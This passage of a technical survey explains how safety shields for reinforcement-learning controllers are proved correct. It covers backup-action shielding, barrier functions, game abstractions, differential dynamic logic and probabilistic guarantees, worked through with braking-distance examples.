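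**A safe plan still works after the robot takes its backup action.** Let h be the safe plan that the human follows at yₜ, and let g be what remains of h after its first action. The human anticipates the robot's backup action, so h must also be safe if the robot begins with it. If r is the human's reward for the first step and J(g) is the value of g at yₜ₊₁, then

**−∞ < J(h) ≤ r + γJ(g).**

The first inequality holds because h is a safe plan. The second holds because J(h) is the worst case over all anticipated robot actions, and the right-hand side covers only sequences that begin with the backup. Since r is not plus infinity, J(g) is above minus infinity, so g is a safe plan at yₜ₊₁. This step uses the assumption that people anticipate the backup action.

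The induction starts at y₀ = x₀, a safe equilibrium state. If the robot takes its backup action, the state does not change, so y₁ is still an equilibrium state and therefore recoverable. If it takes another action, y₁ is recoverable because the check succeeded. The claim therefore holds for t = 0.

Now suppose the claim holds for some t. There are three cases:

- **y**ₜ₊₁ **is recoverable and the human has no safe plan there.** By assumption, the human takes a backup action. It follows that xₜ₊₁ is safe and yₜ₊₂ is recoverable, so the claim holds for t + 1. The state yₜ₊₁ is itself safe because it is recoverable.
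- **The human has a safe plan at y**ₜ₊₁**.** The claim then holds for t + 1 immediately. The human follows a safe plan, and because unsafe states have a reward of minus infinity, both yₜ₊₁ and xₜ₊₁ must be safe.
- **y**ₜ₊₁ **is not recoverable.** The robot must have taken its backup action, since any other action would have led to a recoverable state. Because the claim holds for t, the human had a safe plan at yₜ, and the rest of that plan still works at yₜ₊₁. The previous case then applies.

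Every state in the run is therefore safe. Before the robot does something the human may not expect, it checks that both of them could still stop safely. If the check fails, the robot does something the human anticipates instead.

### Corrections to the printed version

*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* presents the second of these facts, that recoverability lasts for another round, as Lemma II.4. The lemma covers any action the shielded policy takes, but the printed proof covers only the backup action. Lemma II.5 supplies the missing case, that any other action the policy takes leads to a recoverable state. Its proof does not depend on Lemma II.4, so the argument isn't circular and the theorem still holds.

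The proof also needs a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium, in which each agent's backup action leaves the state unchanged, as it does for stopped cars. The printed definition only requires the state to be the same after both agents have acted.

More seriously for programmers who copy the pseudocode, it never defines u_R, the action it uses in the first round of the check. The check starts from the state after the proposed action, so recoverability requires the robot to use its backup action from then on. If a programmer takes u_R to mean the proposed action, the check applies that action twice.

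In the braking example, this mistake would only make the car too cautious. The shield would reject holding speed at 42 metres, because holding it for two seconds would leave 18 metres. In other situations, the mistake can cause a crash. Suppose the barrier blocks only the car's own lane, the next lane is clear, and the car is 30 metres from the barrier at 12 m/s. The policy proposes to move half a lane sideways without slowing down. A correct check rejects this, because the car would be 18 metres from the barrier, still partly in front of it, and could need up to 30 metres to stop. The mistaken check assumes the car will repeat the sideways move and end up in the clear lane, so it accepts. If the policy then proposes to steer back, the shield rejects that and brakes in a straight line, and the car can hit the barrier.

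Using the backup action in the first round fixes the problem. The programmer could also start the check from the state before the proposed action.

The pseudocode also tests only one set per round, but the definition requires the state to be safe after each agent's move. An implementation should test the set after each move. Otherwise, it could miss a collision if the human moves into the robot's path and the robot then moves clear.

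### Fail-safe planning with hidden traffic

The same induction works for self-driving cars, with a planned manoeuvre in place of a single backup action. In *fail-safe planning*, the car follows a new plan only if it has verified a fallback that leads from the plan to a safe state. If it cannot find such a plan in time, it carries out the previous fallback, as the not-at-fault planner RTD-D does with its previous stopping manoeuvre.

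According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), early methods relied on sets of states in which a car could remain safe forever, but these sets usually took too long to compute while driving. In 2018, Pek and Althoff proposed computing smaller sets during the drive. In 2021, they introduced a method that uses convex optimisation, which computers can do quickly, to verify that a fallback to a safe state always exists. The car then never has to compute the full set of states from which it could stay safe.

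*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* extends this to road users that the car cannot see. Its safety argument uses Bastani's induction, but with sets instead of a single simulated run. The argument requires that the car start with a safe fallback and that containment hold for both visible and hidden road users.

In the experiment, a simulated car drives towards a crest at 14 m/s, with a target speed of 15 m/s. Visibility is 50 metres at first but only 15 metres at the crest. The car's fallback is to wait for one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds and then brake at 5 m/s². From 15 m/s, stopping this way takes 3 + 22.5 = 25.5 metres, which is too far to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle just out of sight. To stop within 15 metres, the car has to slow to about 11 m/s.

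A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time when a stationary one appeared. With a safety filter added, the car kept its speed for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not a vehicle was behind the crest. If the road was clear, it then accelerated rapidly until the filter intervened again. The full planner considers possible hidden vehicles when it chooses a plan, so it slowed early and didn't need emergency braking.

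### A safe place to stop

All these proofs need a state in which the backup can end. Zheng and colleagues use the established term *minimal risk condition* for such a state, for example a stop on the road shoulder. If only the shoulder counts as safe, a car in the left lane must be able to cross the other lanes before it stops. When other vehicles block the way, its state is not recoverable, so the shield must prevent it from getting into that position. If any stop counts as safe, the check is much easier to pass, but the car may stop in fast traffic.

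The stopped car must also be safe from everyone who could reach it. If the model includes only one robot car and one human-driven car, the two are in equilibrium once stopped, but a third car could still drive into them. The designer has to include that car in the model or assume the collision won't happen. Zheng and colleagues warn that fallback proofs depend on other road users behaving as modelled, and that the fallback itself could cause a collision if those users behave differently. They also find that research systems rarely connect their formal fallback states to regulators' definition of a minimal risk condition.

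Some machines cannot simply stop. A pole balanced on a cart is in equilibrium only when it is exactly upright, and the slightest disturbance makes it fall. Bastani therefore replaces the equilibrium state with an invariant set around it. A simple feedback controller keeps the pole near vertical, and a computer searches for a function V and a limit ε such that, under this controller, V never increases while it is at most ε. The states where V is at most ε form the invariant set, because a pole that starts in one of them stays among them forever. The backup only has to bring the system into this set.

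Even steady motion can be a safe end state. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026), the backup for a lane-keeping vehicle returns it to the middle of the lane at 5 m/s. The vehicle can continue like this forever because the model has lane boundaries but no obstacles ahead. With a barrier ahead, the same end state would be unsafe.

### Learning a better backup

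A backup that works from only a few states restricts the robot's movement. When Bastani removed the part of his backup that brings the cart back to the invariant set, the shielded cart stayed safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave that set. A backup that works from more states lets the robot go further from the invariant set and still return.

Straight-line braking is an obvious backup for a car, but a drone in the middle of a loop has no equally simple option. Yun and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a backup policy. They first prove that a simple controller keeps the system inside a small *base set*. They then train a neural network to reach this set quickly from elsewhere. The network receives a reward of βᴺ if the system arrives safely after N steps, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and nothing if the system enters an unsafe state first.

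Only the base set and its controller need a proof in advance. Each time the system chooses an action, a computer simulates the learned backup from the current state. If the network is poor, fewer states are recoverable and the policy has less freedom, but the system remains safe.

In the lane-keeping task, the recoverable region was about 43 per cent larger with the learned backup than with a hand-designed one. The vehicle had to follow a path that deliberately left the lane, and its typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. In another task, a drone had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling too low for the full loop. The learned backup could recover from 84 per cent of the relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, it could recover from 69.3 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent. Both backups kept every test run safe.

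These systems change each proposed action as little as necessary to keep the backup available, rather than switching between a policy and a backup. When Yun and colleagues removed this correction from the trained drone controller, none of its runs was safe, so training had not made the policy safe without it.

The comparison also included ordinary model predictive shielding, which was safe in every drone run but in only 97.8 per cent of the lane-keeping runs. The worst violation was 0.67 metres. The theorem rules out such violations under its assumptions, so the implementation must have failed to meet at least one of them. According to the paper, the violations occurred with a controller that acts only at fixed time intervals.

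Learned backups are harder to use when the dynamics are uncertain. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics, so one simulated run is enough to check a backup. With an over-approximated model, the computer would have to bound the neural network's possible actions across a whole set of states. Other work accepts a small probability of failure instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses states that are recoverable with high probability, and *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup together under a probabilistic safety limit.

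A neural network may also learn a manoeuvre that drivers don't anticipate. A learned backup could therefore enlarge the recoverable region but invalidate the guarantee.

### Less caution with the same backup

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that shields of this kind often evaluate the backup rather than the policy's own plan, so these shields may intervene even if the policy would have avoided the danger by itself.

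Suppose the car with a clear lane beside it has a policy that reliably completes the lane change in two seconds. Model predictive shielding blocks the first half of the move because it only checks whether the car could brake safely after one second. A related method called *gatekeeper* simulates the policy for longer and looks for the latest time when the backup would still work. It finds that the car can change lanes and then brake in the clear lane, so it lets the policy continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and it can do so in other states too.

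The disadvantage is that the car passes through states from which braking alone would not prevent a crash. Halfway through the lane change, the car must complete the move to stay safe. The model must therefore predict the policy's next actions correctly and include any vehicle that could enter the clear lane before the move is complete.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original check but changes what happens when it fails. A planner looks up to five steps ahead for a plan that makes progress towards the goal and passes only through states that are recoverable with the plain backup. The robot takes the first action of the best plan and repeats the process. It uses the plain backup only if the planner finds no such plan. The induction still works because the next state is always recoverable.

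To measure this benefit, they define *recovery regret* as the expected reward a robot loses by using its backup instead of the best available action. With enough search, their bound on this loss shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the planner looks ahead and γ is the discount factor.

On eight tasks with moving obstacles, the shield intervened about 21 times per run on average, compared with about 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. In the hardest task, the robot had to pass through openings in two rotating walls to reach its goal. With one of the two robot types tested, ordinary shielding kept pushing the robot back from the first opening, and most runs never got past it. The planner found ways through both walls, and the average total reward rose from −0.9 to 13.0.

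The method requires a perfect deterministic model. It is also slow: whenever the shield intervened, planning took about 0.4 seconds per step, in which time a car at 12 m/s would travel almost 5 metres, although the code was unoptimised.

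## Proofs by barrier functions, games and program logic

A shield that relies on a backup action has to simulate that backup every time the policy acts. Barrier functions, games and program logic do most of this work before the machine starts. All three look for an invariant set of safe states, then permit any action that keeps the next state inside it. A barrier function describes the set by an inequality, a game by a list of cells, and program logic by a formula.

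### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h assigns a number to every state, and the number is negative in every unsafe state. A run is therefore safe as long as h never drops below zero. The designer has to find h and a number η, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that every state with h(x) ≥ 0 has at least one action that satisfies

**h(x′) ≥ (1 − η) h(x) for every next state x′ that the model allows.**

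The policy may take only actions for which the barrier function h satisfies h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) at every next state x′ the model allows, so h loses at most a fraction η of its value per step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − η)ᵗh(x₀), which is never negative if the run starts with h(x₀) ≥ 0. The proof needs containment, meaning that the next states the model allows include the real one, because otherwise the inequality may not hold at the real next state.

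In the braking example, a suitable choice is

**h = gap − D(v),**

where D(v) is the longest distance that the car may need to stop from speed v according to the model. From 12 m/s, D is 30 metres. Full braking never lowers h, because even in the worst case the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Braking is therefore always permitted. Holding the speed shortens the gap by v metres and leaves D unchanged, so the car may hold its speed only if v ≤ ηh.

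| η | Smallest gap at which the car may hold 12 m/s for another second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42 m |
| 0.5 | 54 m |
| 0.1 | 150 m |

With η = 1, the rule makes the same decisions as the shield with a braking backup. Smaller values of η make the car slow down earlier and approach the barrier more gently, but also forbid many actions that are safe.

Checking an action requires evaluating one inequality rather than running a simulation. If the action enters this inequality linearly, a computer can quickly find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. Finding h is harder. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022) point out in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* that with a poorly chosen function, the search may find no permitted action. Designers can avoid this by deriving h from an evasive manoeuvre, as in the braking example.

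### How a small model error adds up

Suppose the policy checks the inequality for only one predicted next state x̂, and the real next state can be up to ε away from it. Let L be the *Lipschitz constant* of h, which means that h differs between two states by at most L times the distance between them. Then

**h(x′) ≥ h(x̂) − Lε ≥ (1 − η) h(x) − Lε.**

Each step can cost an extra Lε. The next step shrinks the accumulated loss by the factor 1 − η and adds another Lε, so the total loss is at most

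**Lε (1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + …) = Lε/η.**

The guarantee weakens from h ≥ 0 to h ≥ −Lε/η. Luo and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a policy that learns part of its dynamics from data.

With L = 1, ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, h can fall to −0.5. If h is the distance to a wall in metres, a prediction error of 5 centimetres per step can put the robot half a metre past the wall. Starting from h = 0, the worst case is −0.05 after one step and −0.33 after ten. With η = 1, h would never fall below −0.05. A small η makes the robot approach the wall more gently, but it also lets errors accumulate.

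L can also be larger than 1. In the braking example, for speeds up to 12 m/s, an extra 1 m/s lengthens the stopping distance by as much as 4 metres, which makes L about 4.1. The same ε and η would then allow h to fall to about −2.1.

The weaker bound also requires that the policy still find an action satisfying the inequality once h is negative. The definition Luo and colleagues use guarantees such an action only where h ≥ 0, but their theorem assumes that the policy finds one in every state.

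A margin of Lε restores the original guarantee. The policy now has to satisfy

**h(x̂) − Lε ≥ (1 − η) h(x).**

Since h(x′) is at least h(x̂) − Lε, it is also at least (1 − η) h(x), so h never becomes negative. The margin Lε in effect replaces the single prediction x̂ with an over-approximated model that contains every state within ε of it. This model contains the true next state x′ exactly when ε bounds the prediction error.

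The corrected inequality is the uncorrected one applied to h − Lε/η, so with the numbers above the designer moves the boundary inwards by half a metre. The margin also makes the condition on h stricter, because a state with h = 0 now needs an action that raises the predicted value of h to at least Lε. In the braking example, the weakest permitted braking only keeps h constant, so this h would no longer meet the condition.

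Luo and colleagues subtract a similar margin for random noise, but they deal with model error by collecting data until ε is small. In one simulation, the policy's pendulum model had a mass and length that were both 80 per cent too large. With a barrier function but no learning, the pendulum left its permitted range of angles. When the policy also learned the missing dynamics, the pendulum stayed within that range as training progressed. Learning also improved performance in a test without obstacles, where a robot in an unknown wind had a cost of 118.6 after ten training episodes, compared with 117.6 for a planner whose model included the true wind and 159.5 for one whose model left it out.

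Both L and ε can be hard to bound. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids bounding them by measuring the error in the inequality itself. While the robot runs, the method compares the predicted and actual values of h(x′) − (1 − η) h(x) and subtracts a high quantile of the differences as the margin. The margin is a single constant, so it doesn't complicate the search for a permitted action, but it covers the error at the next step only with a chosen probability.

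### Games on a finite abstraction

A barrier-function proof requires someone to devise h, but if the states can be grouped into a finite number of cells, a computer can find the invariant set automatically. The computation treats control as a game between the policy and an opponent, who may choose any transition the finite model, or *abstraction*, allows. The *winning region* contains the cells from which the policy can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the opponent does.

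To find this region, the computer starts with all safe cells and repeatedly removes those from which the opponent can force the system out of the remaining set. In the braking example, cells could be 1 metre and 1 m/s wide, with the gap rounded down and the speed rounded up. At 12 m/s, the computer removes the following gaps:

| Round | Gaps removed so far at 12 m/s | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 m | The car may hit the barrier within one second, whatever it does |
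| 2 | Below 21 m | After one second of braking, it may still travel at 9 m/s with less than 9 m left |
| 3 | Below 27 m | The same problem arises one second later, at 6 m/s |
| 4 | Below 30 m | The same problem arises at 3 m/s |
| 5 | No further gaps | The car has stopped |

The computer arrives at the same 30 metres as the earlier calculation, although its input does not specify braking as the right response. The shield then permits only actions that lead to a cell in the winning region, whichever transition the opponent picks.

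### Why the game-based shield is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two *automata*, machines with finitely many states that read the run one step at a time. One automaton enters an error state when the run breaks a safety rule. The other is the abstraction, and it enters its own error state when the run contains something the abstraction excludes. The policy wins if the run never breaks a rule, or if the abstraction reaches its error state first.

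The correctness proof has three steps:

1. The run starts in the winning region.
2. From every state in that region, whatever the shield observes next, at least one action leads back into the region. The shield permits exactly these actions, so it never runs out of options and the run never leaves the region.
3. In the winning region, the rules automaton can be in its error state only if the abstraction has already reached its own.

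A run can therefore break a rule only after the real system does something the abstraction excludes, which is a failure of containment. After that, the construction counts the game as won and the shield permits every action. A designer who wants protection after such a failure has to add it separately.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For any action the shield forbids, they construct a system in which every finite run that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield permitted the action, this system could break a rule no matter what the policy did afterwards. A shield that relies only on the abstraction must therefore forbid the action, because the system it controls could be this one.

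Their water-tank example shows how far ahead such a shield has to plan. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it can be closed again.

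Computing this shield took less than a second, and computing those for two grid worlds and a simulated car took at most two seconds each. The car drove around a block in an image 480 pixels wide, and its shield used only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. The car learned faster with the shield and never crashed, whereas without it the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine may surface, without changing how well the policy played.

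These times are short because the abstractions are small. Computation time depends on the rules and the abstraction, not on the size of the learned policy, so a designer can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. Even so, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that affect safety. Two cars described by eight numbers in total, with 100 values for each number, would need 10¹⁶ cells.

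### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

In a game, the opponent may choose any possible transition, however unlikely. If a robot on a slippery floor has a tiny chance of sliding into a wall from any position, the winning region is empty. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a violation with probability at most p. Its model contains a set of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and the opponent picks the worst ones.

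The computer first finds a function β that bounds the probability of a violation from each state, assuming that the policy acts as safely as it can and the opponent picks the worst probabilities. The shield then keeps a *violation budget*, which starts at p. Along with each action, the policy assigns a new budget to every possible next state, and none of these may be smaller than β there. The shield permits the choice if

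**the worst-case expected value of the next budget is at most the current budget.**

Suppose the budget is 0.05 and an action leads to a risky state with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2. β is 0.2 in the risky state and 0 in the only other state the action can lead to. In the worst case, the risky state uses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the budget, so the shield permits the action. The robot reaches the other state with probability 0.8 in this case, so the remaining 0.01 allows a budget of 0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125 there.

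The expected budget never increases, so it stays at or below p. Once a run has broken a rule, β is 1 and the budget must also be 1. Therefore, at most a fraction p of runs can break a rule, because a larger fraction would raise the expected budget above p.

Conversely, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that for every safe policy, the shield permits some policy that earns almost the same reward, and exactly the same if β is the smallest valid bound. If the shield uses only a simplified version of the state, this result also requires that the simplified history determine the full one.

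Containment now means that the true probabilities lie in the model's sets. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate an interval for each transition from samples and choose the intervals so that, with 95 per cent confidence, they all contain the true probabilities. Samples alone cannot prove that a transition never happens, so the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. For example, suppose this minimum is 5 per cent and the model has 1,000 transitions to estimate. If an action led to the same state in every sample, about 207 samples would be enough to rule out any other next state.

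They tested the shields on two variants each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level whenever they could be computed. On one Pac-Man variant, small samples gave intervals so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level when there were few samples. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the measured safety rates are coarse.

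### Program logic

Finite cells suit grids and valves, but a car moves through continuous space and time. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for systems that combine a computer program with physical motion. A typical safety claim has the form

**Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)\*] Safe.**

Ctrl is the control program, and Plant contains the differential equations of the physical system. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula means that if Init holds at the start, Safe holds after any number of control cycles.

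Ctrl doesn't have to be the learned policy. It can be a *nondeterministic controller*, which lists the permitted actions without choosing among them. For the braking example, with B as the weakest permitted braking and T as the length of a control cycle, the controller could offer two options:

- Brake fully at any time.
- Hold the speed for up to T seconds if the gap is at least vT + v²/(2B).

The proof needs an *invariant*, a formula that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true through every control cycle. Here it is

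**gap ≥ v²/(2B),**

which means that the car can still stop in time. While the car brakes at rate B, the gap shrinks by v metres per second, and so does v²/(2B), so the inequality remains true. Stronger braking shortens the stopping distance faster than the gap. If the car holds its speed, the condition on the second option leaves a gap of at least v²/(2B) at the end of the cycle.

With B = 3 m/s² and T = 1 second, the car may hold 12 m/s if the gap is at least 12 + 24 = 36 metres. The model with one-second steps required 42 metres. The logic avoids the extra 6 metres because it works with continuous motion instead of time steps. The proof also treats B and T as symbols, so a manufacturer who fits different brakes can change the value of B without a new proof.

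A program uses the result as a shield by checking whether each proposed action is among the controller's options and braking if it isn't. The person who writes the model has to find the invariant, and software such as KeYmaera X then checks every step of the proof.

### Shields that learn about their surroundings

A fixed value of B has to cover the worst brakes the designer allows for. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety for a model with unknown quantities and let the shield tighten its bounds on them during operation. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the train can command braking of up to 4 m/s² and the shield's bounds are θ ≥ 0.8 and φ ≤ 0.2, the guaranteed braking is 4 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 3 m/s². If measurements later tighten the bounds to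 θ ≥ 0.95 and φ ≤ 0.1, it rises to 3.7 m/s², and the worst-case stopping distance from 12 m/s falls from 24 to 19.5 metres.

Tightening the bounds must never remove states from the set that the invariant accepts. Otherwise, the shield could accept a state and then classify it as unsafe when new information tightens the bounds.

The measurements are noisy, so every new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The shield deducts this chance from a fixed safety budget and stops updating when the budget runs out. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise by a factor of √n. To prevent cherry-picking, the component that chooses which measurements to average must do so without access to their values, and it may use each one only once.

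The safety theorem applies to environments that Feng and colleagues call *compatible*. From any state that satisfies the invariant, the stated assumptions and the current bounds, any action the controller permits must in reality lead only to next states that Plant can also reach. This is containment in logical form, but it is required only for those states and actions. The model may be wrong about a car 5 metres from the barrier at 12 m/s, for example, because the shield keeps the car out of that state. The measurement noise must also follow the stated distribution.

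The condition also requires one fixed set of unknown values to explain the whole run. If the car measures its brakes on dry road and then reaches ice, θ changes and the environment is no longer compatible. The designer can avoid this by making the unknown depend on position. Feng and colleagues do this for a train on a track with an unknown slope, assuming a limit on how quickly the slope's effect changes. Suppose the slope adds 0.5 m/s² where the train measures it, and its effect can change by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre. Twenty metres further on, the shield has to allow for up to 0.7 m/s². A sudden patch of ice would still violate a limit of this kind.

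They compared adaptive shields with fixed ones and with no shield:

| Task | Reward without shield | Crashes in training without shield | Reward with fixed shield | Reward with adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 94 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
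| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

No shielded policy crashed during training or testing. The adaptive shield recovered almost all of the reward that the fixed shield lost on the aircraft task, and about half on the first train task. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the training time. The tests took place in simulators, so they provide little evidence about containment for a real train.

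### Proving that a neural network stays within the rules

A shield checks each action while the machine runs. If the neural network is fixed, engineers can instead prove beforehand that it never chooses a forbidden action. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, combine the safety proof of a nondeterministic controller with software that analyses neural networks. The software searches for an input that

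**satisfies the invariant but makes the network choose an action outside the controller's options.**

If no input makes the network do something the controller forbids, the controller's proof applies to the network for all time. Verification then doesn't require simulating the network and the vehicle together. Analysing the network without a link to such a proof can be misleading. Several groups had verified some properties of networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, but later work found flight paths that led to near collisions.

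Most network-analysis software handles only linear conditions, but stopping distances involve v². Teuber and colleagues therefore divide the inputs into regions and, in each region, bound the curved conditions with straight lines. They then check every apparent violation against the exact formula. For piecewise-linear networks and polynomial conditions, the method finds a violation if and only if one exists.

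The method was tested on cruise control with two networks, one with two layers of 64 units and the other with four. The analysis took 53 to 144 seconds and showed that the larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of inputs, some of which led to crashes in simulation. After two rounds of further training, in which about 13 per cent of runs started from the unsafe inputs, the network was provably safe except when the cars were almost touching, a case that an emergency-braking backup can cover. The original proof about the controller remained valid, so only the network analysis had to be repeated.

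Other tools simulate the network and the car together. The best of them took 711 seconds to prove safety over a tenth of a second of driving, starting from 0.009 per cent of the states. Teuber and colleagues proved safety from all the states for unlimited time in 70 seconds. However, their model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes, which is an agent fault, the proof no longer applies.

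### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What people have to supply | What limits its scale | Main source of extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | The function h, and a bound on the model's error | Finding h for complicated systems | A small η and the error margin |
| Game | Safety rules and a finite abstraction | The number of cells | Coarse cells |
| Program logic | Equations, a controller, an invariant and sometimes parts of the proof | Expert time | Loose bounds on unknown quantities |

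Games need the least mathematical work, because the designer writes the rules and the abstraction and the computer then finds the invariant set. They suit systems with few safety-relevant quantities. Program logic needs the most expertise, but one proof covers continuous motion and a whole family of machines. Feng and colleagues note that a computer can settle every proof obligation if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations have polynomial solutions, but other models may need manual proofs. Barrier functions are a good choice when a suitable h is already known and the policy must choose quickly among many continuous actions.

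Extra caution matters because it is what lowers the reward a policy can achieve under a shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect shield, which intervenes only if an action could take the system out of the largest invariant safe set. It proves that a policy trained and used with such a shield can achieve as much long-run reward as the best safe policy, even if the training algorithm doesn't know that the shield exists. Overriding actions therefore doesn't by itself reduce the achievable reward.

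Real shields can forbid more actions than safety requires. A game-based shield is the least restrictive one possible for its abstraction, but a coarse abstraction makes the winning region smaller than the real system would allow. A barrier function with η below 1 also forbids some actions that would stay inside its own invariant set. In the braking example, η = 0.1 stops the car from holding 12 m/s at 100 metres, although under the model it could safely hold that speed until 42 metres. A designer who finds a shield too cautious should try a larger η, finer cells or better measurements before weakening the assumptions about other people or the brakes.

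## When containment holds only with some probability

Engineers who learn a model from data can rarely be certain that it contains the real system. Suppose they use noisy measurements to estimate the weakest braking of the car in the braking example. Their procedure gives a correct lower bound for 99.9 per cent of the data sets they might have collected, and this time it gives 3 m/s². The claim "the car always stops in time" then becomes "with probability at least 1 − δ, the car always stops in time", where δ is 0.001.

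### What the probability describes

In this claim, δ limits the probability that the data lead to a wrong bound. Once the engineers have fixed the bound, it is either right or wrong. If a manufacturer installs the model in a million cars, a δ of 0.001 means that there was at most one chance in a thousand of getting a wrong bound, which would affect all million cars. It doesn't mean that a thousand of them will crash.

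Noise during a run, such as gusts of wind, creates a different risk, usually written ε. The two claims are:

**Pr(every permitted run stays in the safe set) ≥ 1 − δ, over the data;**

**for each start state, Pr(the run stays in the safe set) ≥ 1 − ε, over the noise.**

With ε = 0.001, up to about one run in a thousand may end badly, even if the model is perfect. Many methods combine the claims about δ and ε. Neither number includes the risk of an agent or component fault, which the guarantee still does not cover.

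### Paying once or at every step

If a single event makes the model correct everywhere, the deterministic proof applies whenever that event occurs. In the braking example, if 3 m/s² is a lower bound, the induction over backup actions covers every later stop. The risk is therefore δ, however long the car drives.

Other methods only limit the chance of an error at each step. The *union bound* then limits the total risk, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. A policy that acts 10 times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For the bound to keep the total risk over that hour to 0.001, the risk per step can average at most about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. With a risk of 10⁻⁴ per step, the sum is 3.6, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in the hour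 would be 97 per cent.

The union bound doesn't require independence, but it can greatly overestimate the probability that containment fails. If worn brakes make the model wrong for the whole hour, the bound adds the probability of that one problem 36,000 times.

### A model bound that holds everywhere

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, pay δ only once. They learn the dynamics with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every combination z of state and action. The standard deviation is small near recorded data and large elsewhere. After each update, they keep every function f that satisfies

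**|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ √β σ(z) for every z,**

for this update and all earlier ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real dynamics satisfy this condition after every update, so collecting more data doesn't use up more of the risk.

The planner accepts a plan only if, for every remaining function, the plan satisfies the constraints and ends in a known safe set. It also allows for the worst disturbance within a known limit, so there is no separate ε. The system can therefore learn in one continuous run without resets.

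A smaller δ costs little. For m state variables,

**√β = B + √(G + 2 ln(m/δ)),**

where G grows with the information in the data. With B = 1, G = 20 and m = 4, reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises √β from 6.7 to 8.1. The model becomes 22 per cent wider, and the bound on the risk is 10,000 times smaller.

The constant B limits how sharply the dynamics can vary relative to the *kernel*, a function that sets how similar the behaviour should be at similar states. B is difficult to set because engineers have to know it in advance and cannot confirm it from the data. A road where braking deceleration drops from 5 to 2 m/s² within a metre needs a much larger B than a uniformly dry one. If B is too small, containment is no longer guaranteed with probability 1 − δ.

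### Checking a backup by simulation

Early shields for random disturbances assumed that the designer knew the dynamics and the distribution of the noise. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulated the backup policy many times and drew a box around the simulated states at each step. The shield allowed the learned policy to act if the boxes were safe and the last one lay in an invariant set. They proved that a recoverable state is followed by another with high probability, but their theorem does not bound the risk over a long run.

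Their experiments used 1,500 simulated runs. With that many runs, four state variables and 99 per cent confidence, their formula allows each box to miss about 16 per cent of future states. The union bound on the probability of a miss over seven steps therefore exceeds 1.

Li and Bastani also took two shortcuts. They estimated the invariant set from simulations without proving that the system stays in it, and computed the boxes from one start state and reused them everywhere. Every shielded run in the experiments was safe, but they acknowledge that these shortcuts break the guarantee. Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, repeat the criticism and replace both shortcuts.

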